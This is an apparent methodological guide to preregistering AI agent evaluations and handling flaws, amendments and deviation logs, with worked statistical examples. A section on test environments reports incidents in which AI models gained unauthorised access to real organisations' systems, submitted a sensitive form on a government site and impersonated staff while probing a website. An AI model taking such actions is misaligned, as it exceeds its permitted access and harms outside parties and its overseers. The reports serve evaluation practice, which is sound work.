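Sometimes the evaluator has to repeat or discard more than the part that failed. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* reports repeating a whole block of runs that had to be moved to another computer when half finished. Finishing the block there would have mixed the difference between the computers with the effect under study. Zhu and Zhang discarded an entire day's data after two programs wrote to the same folder, although only 21 of the readings conflicted.

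If later runs depend on earlier ones, the evaluator also has to undo the effects of the fault. In each campaign in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), an agent repeatedly tries to improve a robot's skills, and the campaign stops after too many rounds without progress. When the provider began rejecting requests, the software recorded the empty replies as rounds without progress. The operator voided those rounds before seeing the final exam score of one affected campaign, and returned each campaign to its earlier state. The operator moved the voided files aside instead of deleting them, so readers can still inspect them.

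Discarding runs unread is much safer than discarding them after reading the scores. Suppose an outage may have disturbed ten of B's runs, and B normally completes half its tasks. If the evaluator discards and repeats all ten unread, as Nabi and colleagues did with eight runs, the expected number of successes is still five. If the evaluator reads the scores first and repeats only the failures, the expected number rises to 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. Over B's 62 tasks, that raises its expected score by four percentage points without any improvement in B's performance.

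A good reason for discarding a run doesn't remove this problem. Lencevicius studied why an agent scores 63 points higher on a set of puzzle games in one harness than in another, and registered a prediction that sending the model its own earlier reasoning would account for at least half of the gap. One run scored 71.43 before it broke down because the model's reasoning had used up the space allowed for summaries. Lencevicius had seen how far the run got before writing an amendment that raised the limit and replaced the run, and the replacement scored 18.06.

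Earlier reasoning accounts for 57% of the gap with the replacement run, so the prediction holds, but 35% with the original run, so it fails. The repair was sensible, and the harness's developers later removed the same limit. But two runs of another configuration had scored 58.17 and 18.11, so luck could explain much of the difference. Lencevicius reports both versions, and the result under the original rules is safer to rely on.

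### Running out of money, or liking the result

Stopping when the money runs out is usually harmless, because spending doesn't depend on which agent is ahead. The evaluator should fix the order of work beforehand, as in Qian's study, so that they can't choose which comparison to leave unfinished. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* did the same with a time limit, setting a 24-hour cutoff and running its blocks in order of priority.

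Cutting a study to save money can introduce bias if the evaluator chooses what to cut after seeing results. Lencevicius reviewed costs when the scores for two of the four harness configurations were known, then dropped the planned second run of every configuration and several other parts of the study. Money was a real constraint, since the study still cost $750 after these cuts. But the scores could have influenced what was cut, and a second run would have made the conclusion less dependent on the run that was replaced. In a later replication, Lencevicius preregistered a cost rule and used it to drop one condition before any of the main runs.

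The same distinction applies to adding money. If our evaluator's budget runs out with three tasks left, an amendment that adds $36 to run them does no harm, provided nobody has seen the success rates.

Suppose the evaluator finishes all 124 runs, finds 28 successes for A and 38 for B (*p* = 0.07), and then runs a second batch of the same size. If A and B are in fact equally good, a test on the combined data has about a 17% chance of favouring B at the 5% level, because B was already ahead in the first batch. PCI Registered Reports allows researchers to look at results partway through, but only at points stated in advance and with a correction for the extra tests.

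Without such a plan, the evaluator can analyse the second batch on its own. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* did this. It added ten blocks after the first ten had been read, and committed the analysis of the new blocks as a separate replication before running them. For our evaluator, that would require another $496 and new tasks, and the second batch would have to reach significance without the first batch's data.

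## What should happen when a design flaw is found after the analysis?

Once the analysis is done, the evaluator knows the result and can work out how each possible correction would change it. But leaving the flaw uncorrected would give readers a number the evaluator knows is wrong. The safest course is to report the registered analysis alongside a corrected one, then decide how much of the original claim still holds. That depends mainly on which part of the evaluation was flawed.

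### What the flaw damaged

| Faulty part | Example | Does rescoring stored outputs fix it? | Does it take new runs? | When to withdraw the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | It passes empty answers | Usually | Only if the harness didn't save what a correct scorer needs | The result depends on outputs that nobody can rescore |
| Tasks | A task has no correct answer | Yes, by dropping the task for every configuration | Only if too few sound tasks remain | The claim was mainly about the faulty tasks |
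| Treatment | B ran without one of its tools | No | Yes | At once, until the new runs are in |
| Environment | Test accounts kept changes from earlier runs | Only if the records show which runs the fault affected | Usually | Nobody can tell which runs the fault affected |
| Decision rule | The plan doesn't define a term in the rule | No, but the evaluator can apply each reasonable reading | Only if the readings disagree | The readings disagree and there is no money for new runs |

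A fault in the scorer is usually the easiest flaw to repair. The agents never saw the scorer, so a correct one would not have changed their behavior, and the evaluator can run the repaired version on the stored outputs of both configurations.

A flaw is harder to fix when the stored outputs don't hold enough information. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that τ-bench counts empty responses as successes on some tasks. In these tasks the customer wants something that company policy forbids, so a good agent refuses and leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, and such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. No scorer that reads only the database can tell the two agents apart, but one that reads the transcripts usually can, so the transcripts are worth storing.

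The same paper criticises SWE-bench Verified for having too few tests, which lets some wrong repairs pass. It estimates that such faults can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so an agent that really completes 20% of tasks might score 40%.

If a task is broken, the evaluator can drop it for every configuration, whether the agent passed or failed. But broken tasks are seldom a random sample. If they all involve refunds, for example, the remaining tasks can't support a claim about customer service in general, and the evaluator has to narrow the claim.

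The treatment is what is supposed to differ between the groups, which in our example is the agent configuration. If B was missing a tool, a scorer can't work out what B would have done with it. Karim and Keon had to correct their faulty prompts to learn how little the faults had mattered. In a live evaluation, the evaluator should normally repeat A's runs as well as B's, because new B runs made weeks later would reflect both the repair and any changes in the models or websites since the original runs.

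A flaw in the decision rule doesn't affect the data, but it makes the verdict uncertain. Even a missing definition can cause this, like the undefined noise threshold in Qian's plan. If every reasonable reading of the rule gives the same verdict, the evaluator can keep it. Otherwise the verdict should be "inconclusive", because the evaluator would be choosing a reading already knowing which verdict it gives.

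### Why a correct repair can still be biased

People search harder for faults in results they don't like. Most evaluations contain some faults, so a determined search will probably find one. Each correction may be right, but deciding when to search and when to stop based on whether they like the results introduces bias.

Suppose A and B are equally good and the evaluator hopes for B. By chance, a test at the 5% level will produce a significant win for A 2.5% of the time and one for B just as often. Suppose also that the evaluator audits the scorer only when A wins, and that these audits find real faults whose correction removes half of A's wins. False wins for A fall to 1.25%, while false wins for B stay at 2.5%. Every correction was right and there are fewer false wins overall, but two thirds of those that remain favour B.

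An audit is fairer if it would have happened whatever the result. If the evaluator didn't plan one, the next best option is to search beyond the runs that prompted it. The evaluator can write down what the audit will cover before starting, apply it to every task in both groups, and look for errors in both directions, including correct answers that the scorer rejected. Any judgement calls should go to someone who doesn't know which configuration produced which output. Moutesidis went further and had a model look for flaws in a result that looked good, which evaluators rarely have much incentive to do.

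None of this fully restores the protection of the original plan, because the decision to audit may still have depended on the result. A plan can prevent much of the problem by including an audit of the scorer on a fixed sample of outputs and a rule for handling faulty tasks. A correction made under that rule could count as part of the confirmatory analysis.

### A correction to the comparison of A and B

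Our evaluator's plan contained no such rule. The batch is finished, and under the registered scorer A passes 36 of 62 tasks (58%) and B passes 25 (40%), a gap of 17.7 percentage points (*p* ≈ 0.048). According to the decision rule, the evaluator should report that A completes more tasks, which is the opposite of what the evaluator had predicted.

The evaluator then examines the scorer and finds that it accepts empty answers on 12 tasks, six in each group. The correct outcome on these tasks is an unchanged account, as in τ-bench. A passed all six of these tasks in its group and B passed one of six, so five of A's 11 extra successes came from tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

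There is more than one way to correct this:

| Treatment of the 12 tasks | A | B | A's lead | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them, as registered | 36 of 62 (58%) | 25 of 62 (40%) | 17.7 points | 0.048 |
| Drop all 12 | 30 of 56 (54%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 10.7 points | 0.26 |
| Count the seven passes as failures | 30 of 62 (48%) | 24 of 62 (39%) | 9.7 points | 0.28 |
| Drop only the seven passes | 30 of 56 (54%) | 24 of 61 (39%) | 14.2 points | 0.12 |

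Dropping only the passes is wrong, because it removes all of A's faulty tasks but leaves five of B's in the count as failures. Counting the passes as failures is defensible if the agents really did nothing, but it would penalise an agent that understood the policy and rightly refused. Dropping all 12 faulty tasks is the best simple correction, because it doesn't depend on how either agent did.

The evaluator could also read the seven transcripts and decide which passes were genuine. If only A's six were genuine, A's lead on the full set would rise to 19.4 points (*p* = 0.03). If only B's was genuine, the lead would fall to 8.1 (*p* = 0.37). The result would therefore depend on a few judgements about whether an agent had refused or merely given up. A reader who had seen the scores could also easily guess which agent wrote most of the transcripts, so these judgements are useful as a supplement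 but not reliable enough to decide the result.

The evaluator also searched only for lenient scoring. Suppose an equally careful search for strict scoring found four correct answers by A that the scorer had rejected, and none by B. A would then have 34 of 56 against B's 24, a lead of 17.9 points (*p* = 0.06), which is almost the same as the original lead. The 10.7-point figure is only partly corrected until the evaluator has made that search.

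The evaluator can report that A led by 17.7 points under the registered analysis, that the scorer was faulty on 12 tasks, and that A led by 10.7 points with those tasks excluded, with a 95% interval from about −8 to 29 points. The overall verdict is inconclusive. The evaluator can't keep the claim that A completes more tasks, because the result that supported it counted empty answers as completed tasks. The evaluator also can't claim that the two agents are equally good, because the interval still includes a large lead for A. A's passes on the faulty tasks may be worth an exploratory note, since they could mean that A often refuses correctly or that it often does nothing.

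The evaluator hoped B would win, and the correction conveniently turns B's loss into a draw. Readers therefore need to see the registered result beside the corrected one, not in a footnote, and to know that the evaluator found the fault after seeing that A had won.

A correction can also create a significant result. Suppose A had passed 33 tasks and B 25 (*p* = 0.15), and on the 12 faulty tasks B had passed six and A one. Dropping those tasks would leave A with 32 of 56 and B with 19 of 56, a gap of 23 points (*p* = 0.01). This result should count as exploratory because the evaluator chose the analysis after an inconclusive outcome and would presumably not have announced a win for A without it. In general, a late correction is enough to justify weakening a claim, but making a new or stronger claim requires new data.

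To establish that A is better, the evaluator needs a fresh batch. The evaluator should first repair the scorer and test it with an agent that does nothing, then lock a new plan and use new tasks. As with any second batch, the results should be analysed separately from the first.

Such a batch may not be worth the money. If A's true lead is 10.7 points, another 124 runs at $4 each would have only about a 22% chance of producing a significant result in A's favour. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 343 runs per configuration and cost about $2,740. An evaluator who can't afford that should publish the inconclusive result.

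### Counting a pilot after seeing later runs

A late change can affect which runs count without changing how they are scored. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) studied whether an AI agent could choose its own research question, carry out the study and write a paper without research advice from people. After a pilot (run 014), Fujimura froze the system and preregistered five more runs (015 to 019). In the plan, Fujimura excluded the pilot and promised to report every run.

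After runs 015 to 017 had finished and Fujimura had seen their results, an amendment counted the pilot as the first of the five runs. Run 018 had not yet begun, and run 019 never took place. The paper justifies the change by noting that the pilot had used the same instructions, models and settings as the later runs, which Fujimura verified by redeploying the frozen files and comparing them. One difference was that the pilot's workspace contained no earlier runs. The paper reports the amendment as a deviation and mentions it in the abstract.

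All five counted runs produced a finished paper. But four of them were already known successes when the plan was amended, so only one run could still fail. The original plan would have left two. If each remaining run had an 80% chance of finishing, the amendment raised the chance of all five succeeding from 64% to 80%. Failure was a real possibility, since run 018 completed its first draft with 17 minutes left before the deadline, and run 015 with 18.

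The amendment doesn't seem to have made the papers look better. Two outside AI reviewers gave the five papers average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of ten, and without the pilot the averages would have been 5.5 and about 4.3. The amendment also affects the main claim only modestly. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true completion rate as low as 55%, and four in four with a rate as low as 47%.

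It would be cleaner to claim that four out of four preregistered runs succeeded, after a successful pilot. This claim requires no new runs, although a new run, 019, would have been better still. The recorded API charges were only about $2 a run, on top of the subscriptions the agents used, and first drafts took between seven and 18 hours.

Fujimura also switched both outside reviewers from plain-text versions of the papers to the published PDFs after one of them had already scored the plain text. The main results use the PDF reviews, an appendix gives the earlier ones, and the paper discloses that the switch came after the first scores. This resembles a scorer change, and reporting both sets is the right remedy because the content of the papers had not changed.

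In run 018, which produced one of the AI-written papers, the agent tested whether numerical summaries of satellite images helped to match similar wetlands. Before seeing any results, it planned comparisons with scrambled summaries and wrote a rule for qualifying the result. The scrambled summaries changed the matching about as much as the real ones did, but the abstract of the first draft presented an improvement without applying the rule. A reviewing model caught this, and the agent reported in the final paper that it had not established any improvement due to the satellite data. This late correction carries little risk of bias because it restored a rule that predated the results.

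### Changing the main outcome between two halves of the data

Some studies set aside part of their data so that they can learn from the rest. *From Mutation to Medication* (Ashrafi and Daneshjou, 2026) tested whether language models recommend a cancer drug when the patient's tumour has a mutation that a curated database lists as making it resistant to that drug. Each model could strongly recommend the drug, suggest considering it, call the evidence insufficient or advise against it.

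Ashrafi and Daneshjou's plan divided the genes into an EXPLORE half and a CONFIRM half. The main outcome was originally endorsement, which included both "strongly recommend" and "consider". After analysing the EXPLORE half, they concluded that "consider" isn't always a mistake, because a doctor may have legitimate reasons to weigh a drug despite signs of resistance. That same day, before using the CONFIRM half, they amended the plan to count only strong recommendations towards the main outcome and made endorsement a secondary outcome.

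Ashrafi and Daneshjou acknowledge that the EXPLORE results could have influenced this change but the CONFIRM results couldn't have. If the new outcome had looked better in the EXPLORE half, they might have found the medical argument more persuasive. The CONFIRM half could still contradict them, so the amended test keeps most of its value as a confirmatory test of those genes.

In the CONFIRM half, the models should have recommended drugs less often when the mutation conferred resistance. This difference was significant for three of nine models on the amended outcome and for five on the original. The amendment therefore weakened the headline result, which is some evidence against a self-serving choice, and readers can see this only because the paper reports both outcomes. Ashrafi and Daneshjou describe the registered result as null to weak and say the test had too little statistical power.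 The CONFIRM half covered only 14 genes.

After seeing the CONFIRM results, they introduced another measure. A raw endorsement rate can mislead because some models endorse almost anything. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, endorsed 81.4% of drugs in cases where the mutation causes resistance and 82.3% in cases where it makes the drug work. The new measure subtracts the rate in resistance cases from the rate in cases where the drug works, within groups that share a gene and a strength of evidence, and then averages the differences, so a model that ignores the mutation scores about zero.

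This measure is probably better than the registered one, but it is still not confirmatory. Six of the nine models scored reliably above zero over the full data, but only three of those six did in the CONFIRM half alone. Even the CONFIRM half is no longer a fresh test, because Ashrafi and Daneshjou had already seen its data when they designed the measure. They label every result based on the measure exploratory.

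The new measure also again counts "consider" as an endorsement, the definition that the amendment had demoted. The stated reason is that this is the more conservative test. When only strong recommendations count, all nine models score above zero, whereas under the broader definition Qwen scores −2.1 points. The broader definition is a reasonable choice, but the example shows how a sound argument for one outcome can be replaced by a sound argument for another once the results are known. To confirm the new measure, someone would have to lock its definition and apply it to cases not used to design it.

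If an evaluator has as little data as we do, holding back half of it leaves both halves too small to reliably detect any but very large gaps.

### When the test environment was not what the plan assumed

An environment fault can go unnoticed for months because the runs still finish and produce scores. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests meant to run in a closed simulation. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

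The earliest of these incidents dated from April 2026. Neither company knew about the open connection until late July. After OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic began searching its stored transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It notified Irregular and began contacting the organisations on July 27, and published its account on July 30.

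An evaluator should first stop the tests and tell the people affected, then decide which results are still valid. Rescoring the runs won't help, because a model in a properly closed environment would have acted differently. Dropping only the six runs that broke into something would be a poor repair, since other runs may have used the open connection without doing so.

Excluding only the runs in which the model turned to real systems could also bias the results. In two of the three incidents, it did so after it had trouble reaching its intended target. Excluding such runs would remove attempts that were already going badly and raise the model's average score. The evaluator should instead exclude every run in which the connection was open, whatever the model did with it, and repeat those runs in a closed environment if the result still matters.

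The first search of the transcripts, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of runs that also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. They contained a fourth incident, from January, so the fault went back further than the first account implied.

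Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is a good reason to date a correction and describe how the search worked, because a count such as "three cases" means little unless readers know what the search covered.

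In its July account, Anthropic also explained the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). In September, it published a separate assessment of the models' alignment in all four incidents. An evaluator who records the facts separately from the explanation can later revise the explanation without casting doubt on the facts.

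The number of flaws depends on how people count them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario and treats later disclosures by its customers as the same issue. Anthropic's July account describes three incidents in three different fictional scenarios. A count of causes is useful for fixing the environment, but readers can't work out from it how many results are in doubt.

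Internet access isn't a design flaw if the plan intended it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found agents acting beyond the scope of the test in ten of 122 cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had deliberately given the company's model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access. The environment was as planned, so that access doesn't invalidate the other runs. The evaluator still has to stop and report the unauthorised actions, and the plan's rules should determine how to score the runs that contained them.

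These problems also occur outside cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In one case, it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the impact minimal, but withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request. A public correction may therefore have to omit details that the evaluator keeps in its private record.

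Sometimes the organisation that the agents targeted reports what happened. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three events in October 2026, during an alignment evaluation that involved another company, Trajectory Labs. The agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff but accessed no private data.

Our evaluator's rule for stopping the batch when an agent breaks the access rules works only if a person or a program checks the logs while the batch is running. In its July account, Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time, or checking every route to the internet before the tests began, could have exposed the open connection sooner.

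## What makes an amendment transparent, and who checks it?

A transparent amendment gives a sceptical reader enough information to undo the change and to judge whether the results could have prompted it. A dated note saying that the plan changed isn't enough for either. The reader needs these entries:

| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Dates | When the evaluator made the change, and when they wrote it down |
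| Original text | The exact wording of the locked plan |
| New text | The exact wording that replaces it |
| Reason | What prompted the change |
| Who decided | Everyone who proposed or approved it, including any AI agent |
| Evidence seen | Every score, log, cost or summary that those people had already seen |
| Claims affected | Each conclusion that depends on the changed rule |
| Both results | The outcome under the old rule and under the new one, or why the old rule can no longer apply |

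Agha (2026), in *Algorithmic Penalty for Non-Native Voices in Medical Publishing*, preregistered a test of five commercial detectors of AI-written text and promised to register every deviation with its date, rationale and an amendment number. Those details help a reader find an amendment, but a reader can't tell from them what the researcher knew when writing it.

The original text has to stay readable because the comparison is impossible without it. If our evaluator edited the locked plan to leave out the 12 faulty tasks, a new reader would find that the plan and report agree perfectly. The edited file would fail a hash check, but the reader still couldn't tell what it used to say. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, avoided this problem in a study of whether later stages of training make language models invent more references. After freezing 900 questions,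 Naboulsi found that 45 used court opinions too recent for the design, and replaced those questions in a new file. Both files have published hashes. Most of the questions are still secret, but reviewers can ask for the full set.

The most important entry in an amendment is the evidence the researchers had already seen when they wrote it, because the same wording can be an ordinary repair or a way to rescue a result, depending on what they had seen. The entry should name the specific results, since "after some results" is too vague.

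Many evaluators now work with AI agents, which makes it harder to say who decided on an amendment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with a coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An evaluator could therefore sincerely write "I decided to drop the 12 tasks" even though an agent that had read the scores suggested it first.

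Trattner (2026) argues in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* that researchers should keep a short record as they work, because journals ask only whether they used AI, not which choices it shaped. For an amendment, the evaluator could attach the conversation with the agent.

### The entry for the scorer flaw

For the comparison of A and B, the amendment could look like this:

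| Entry | Amendment 1 |
|---|---|
| Dates | The evaluator ran the main analysis on 11 November 2026, found the fault on 12 November, and made and recorded the change on 13 November |
| Original text | "The attached script, version 1.0.0, which reads the final state of the test account", applied to all 124 tasks |
| New text | The same script, applied to 112 tasks. The attached list names the 12 that drop out, six per configuration |
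| Reason | On these 12 tasks the correct outcome is an unchanged account, so the script passes an agent that does nothing |
| Who decided | The evaluator, alone. Nobody else reviewed the change |
| Evidence seen | All 124 scores and the result of the main test. The evaluator examined the scorer only after seeing that A had won, contrary to the prediction |
| Claims affected | The evaluator withdraws the claim that A completes more tasks. Success by type of task and cost per completed task, both exploratory, also change |
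| Both results | Original rule: A leads by 17.7 points (*p* = 0.048). New rule: A leads by 10.7 points (*p* = 0.26), which is inconclusive |
| Not yet checked | Whether the script also rejects correct answers |

The evidence entry is uncomfortable to write because it discloses that the evaluator had a motive to look for faults. Leaving it out would make the amendment look like routine maintenance. The last row goes beyond the standard entries, but an evaluator who has looked for errors in only one direction should disclose that.

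The evaluator should give the amendment its own hash and timestamp and leave the old plan and manifest unchanged. The amendment belongs in the same registry entry as the plan, where evaluators who follow PREP-Eval also file the final report.

### Three recent logs

Three studies from 2026 show different ways to organise such a record. They concern language models as graders or writers, but the same formats would work for agent runs.

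Naboulsi lists 14 amendments in a table with a column for the evidence in hand when each was written. The wording comes from the amendments themselves. No model had produced any output when the first was written, but a null result on one of the main hypotheses was already known by the thirteenth, so a sceptic can check that one first.

The thirteenth amendment discloses that the study ran only 12 of the 23 models in its plan. Naboulsi had cut the rest to save computing costs and never recorded the cut. A comparison of the planned list with the list used in the analysis revealed it on September 4, 2026, after the main analysis. With 12 models, the chance of detecting an effect of the planned size was 73%, not the 97.5% in the plan, so the null result was much weaker evidence against such an effect than it seemed.

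Naboulsi then committed to adding exactly three of the missing models and to reporting the result whatever it was. With 15 models the chance of detection was 83%, and the result was null again. The paper gives both analyses. This is a reasonable repair because the new rule came before the new runs and didn't depend on the size of the first estimate.

The case also shows why an amendment needs two dates, one for the change and one for its disclosure. The log dates the disclosure to September 6, but an amendment from June 15 had already listed the 12 models in a table of codes. A reader of the log in July would not have known that the design had shrunk by half.

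The tenth amendment covered a result that the plan had left out. The plan compared a prompt that asked for citations with one that asked only for a long answer. It set out how to interpret a larger rise in invented references under the citation prompt, or no real difference, but not a larger rise under the long-answer prompt. An exploratory test on another model then pointed to that third result. Naboulsi drafted a rule under which the study's thesis would have survived all three outcomes, but two rounds of review rejected it. The final rule counted the third outcome as a loss for the thesis. The citation prompt ultimately produced more invented references, by 28 points after a correction to the grading and by 13 without it. The paper describes the rejected draft, so readers can see how easily an amendment can protect a claim from every possible result.

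Even this table omits some deviations, which the text after it describes. In one, Naboulsi ran an experiment only on a small model because the budget had run out. The planned main test was meant to use a model almost nine times larger, so that hypothesis is still untested.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* studies whether a grader makes different mistakes on different versions of an agent. Its log groups changes under headings such as execution and design, times many of them to the minute, and records what the team had observed in each dataset when each change was made. When an outage cut off one of the four graders, the team had not read any verdicts for the main dataset but already knew the results for a set of customer-service tasks. Labeling the change "before data" would have hidden this. The provider caused the outage, so the team had little opportunity to choose which grader to lose,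 but the log lets readers consider whether it did.

The log also records the correction of a mistaken claim that the study was publicly preregistered. The plan and log are in a private repository, so a sceptic can look for inconsistencies in the times but can't confirm that the times are accurate.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tests what happens when a newer version of a model replaces an older one as a grader of research proposals. Its register is organised by test instead of by change, and lists the locked plan that covers each test, whether the test was confirmatory or exploratory, and the result, including failures.

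For example, an exploratory analysis found that giving both graders a list of a proposal's defects narrowed the gap between them by 0.21 standard deviations more than giving them a mismatched list did. A preregistered replication on another pair of graders found no such effect (−0.08, with an interval from −0.49 to 0.33). The replication is in the next row, so readers who find the first result will see it too.

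A register makes omissions easier to notice, including Zhang and Yang's own. The register's caption lists five lock files, but the rest of the paper refers to six, and the one left out covers three confirmatory tests. Zhang and Yang say they have released all six, so this is probably a slip in the caption. The register is also supposed to list every test, but it leaves out several they added later, such as a comparison of two OpenAI models. These tests appear only in a separate list of 17 amendments, which gives the stage of the study for each amendment but no dates.

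| Log | What a sceptic could detect | What a sceptic could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Naboulsi | Amendments that followed an unwelcome result | Changes that nobody recorded at the time |
| *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* | Changes to a dataset after the team knew its results | Wrong times, because the repository is private |
| Zhang and Yang | Failed tests, and exploratory results presented as confirmatory | The order of amendments and results |

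Combining the evidence column with a register of tests would take our evaluator almost no extra work, because the plan has only one main test and three exploratory analyses.

Numbering the entries also lets readers see how many have been left out. *LLM Judges as Raters* numbers every decision in the project's log and publishes those that affect an analysis or a claim. It identifies the others, such as decisions about licensing and infrastructure, only by their range of numbers. Readers can also see a small inconsistency, since entries 27 and 28 fall within a range described as operational but appear among the deviations that affect claims.

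### Standards from medicine and psychology

Medical researchers have more experience with changed plans. SPIRIT 2025 (Chan, Boutron and colleagues), a guideline for trial protocols, requires each protocol to include a version date, an identifier and a plan for telling the relevant parties about important changes. CONSORT 2025 (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues), the companion guideline for reports of finished trials, requires authors to report and give reasons for important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses they had not specified in advance.

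The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov keeps a public history of every record, and researchers must update most records at least once a year. OSF, another public registry, lets researchers update a registration if they give a justification, and it keeps the earlier version available.

*Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) offers a template for reporting deviations in psychology. For each deviation, researchers give its type, the reason, the timing, the original wording, what they did instead, and how it likely affects the interpretation of the results. The list at the start of this section is similar, but its main additions for agent evaluations are who decided and the results under both versions.

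*When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) explains how to judge a recorded deviation. A test is severe if it would probably have contradicted the claim had the claim been false. A deviation can make a test less severe, but it can also make the conclusion more valid, so deviating from a plan is sometimes better than following it.

Our scorer amendment reduced the test's severity and improved its validity. Suppose A and B are equally good, and an evaluator who hopes for B sees the results with and without the 12 tasks before deciding whether to drop them. The two tests share 112 of 124 tasks, so their correlation is about √(112/124) = 0.95, and the chance of a false win for B rises from 2.5% to about 3.2%, a small loss of severity. The true loss is larger by an unknown amount, because the evaluator might have accepted other corrections. The gain in validity is clear, since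 the registered scorer counted empty answers as completed tasks.

Most of these rules apply directly to agent runs, but their timing doesn't. A yearly update is reasonable for a five-year trial but useless for a three-day batch of runs, so an evaluator should record a change before the next run starts.

The duty to inform trial participants and ethics committees has no direct equivalent when the only subjects are AI agents. But live agents can affect people outside the study, so website owners may need to know if an amendment gives the agents more access.

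Medical guidelines also assume that only the researchers can change a treatment, but a provider can change a hosted model during a study. *Auditing a Moving Target* repeated an audit of hiring-style bias in investment decisions three times over 13 months, with 248,400 model calls. A year later, the same model name produced a significantly different pattern of bias. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring models. The paper recommends recording the model version for every response, and an amendment should likewise list the versions used in the runs before and after it.

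It is also unclear which changes are "important" enough to report. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* logs even a change in the number of parallel workers, which few readers will care about. But deciding what to leave out is another choice that can favour the evaluator. A full log in the released files and a short table in the report would suit both readers who want every change and those who want only the main ones.

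### How well do researchers keep to their plans?

Researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between 2015 and 2017. Only two had no deviations. Researchers disclosed all the deviations in one of the other 25 studies and none in nine. Most of the deviations concerned sample size, exclusions or statistical analysis.

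Medical trials have a similar problem despite older rules and public registries. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their registered plans. The average paper correctly reported 76% of its planned primary outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added 5.4 outcomes without saying they were new. The team sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

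A review of many such comparisons by the TARG Meta-Research Group (2023) suggests that discrepancies in the primary outcome are usually less common than this. It estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and between 50% and 75% in a secondary one. Not every discrepancy is an attempt to improve a result, as some researchers may have forgotten to update a registry.

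It is hard to measure whether researchers followed a vague plan. If a plan says only "exclude low-quality responses", readers can't enforce the rule because any exclusion could be said to comply. *Pre-Analysis Plans* (2021) examined 195 plans that economists and political scientists registered between 2011 and 2016 to see whether they were clear, precise and comprehensive enough to serve their purpose. The results varied widely.

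Prompting researchers might improve reporting. Hoces de la Guardia (2025), in *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines and Publication Patterns in Economics*, plans to check about 400 registered economics studies against a minimal reporting standard and to run a randomised trial of a way to get more planned analyses reported. The project's detailed plan is under embargo until the trial ends, because the researchers it studies could otherwise read it.

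There doesn't seem to be a comparable count for AI evaluations. The psychology and medical samples are about a decade old, and practice may have improved since. Still, an outsider has little reason to assume that evaluators of agents keep to their plans better than researchers whose journals had given them a badge for preregistering.

### Who could check an agent evaluation?

Peer reviewers are the obvious people to check amendments, but comparing a plan with a paper is slow, and the letters from *COMPare* suggest that some journals have little interest in doing it. The comparison is easier if the evaluator releases the plan, the log and the raw transcripts together.

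Reading a few random transcripts can be an effective check. In our example, seven of the 124 runs passed on tasks where an empty answer counts as success. A reviewer who reads ten random transcripts has a 45% chance of seeing at least one of those seven, and one who reads 30 has an 86% chance. The reviewer would still have to notice that something is wrong.

Funders have more leverage than reviewers because they can withhold the last payment until they receive a report on every planned test. They can also compare the budget with the provider's invoices. Qian, for example, promised in a funding proposal to stop if the agents failed an early check, and a funder could easily verify whether that promise was kept.

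Independent evaluators could do a fuller check, but someone has to pay them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. The paper proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators independently. Such a body could require a registered plan for accreditation.

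Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This also makes auditing difficult, but checking a stored plan against stored logs is one part of an audit that doesn't get harder when a new model comes out.

Much of that comparison needs no judgement, so ordinary code can do it. For our evaluator's plan, a script could check these rules:

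| Rule in the plan | Check against the logs |
|---|---|
| One run per task | Look for any task with two run records |
| Fixed models, prompts and tools | Compare the model name in each response, and the hash of each prompt and tool file, with the manifest |
| At most $12 per run and $498 per batch | Add up the cost of every call and compare the total with the invoice |
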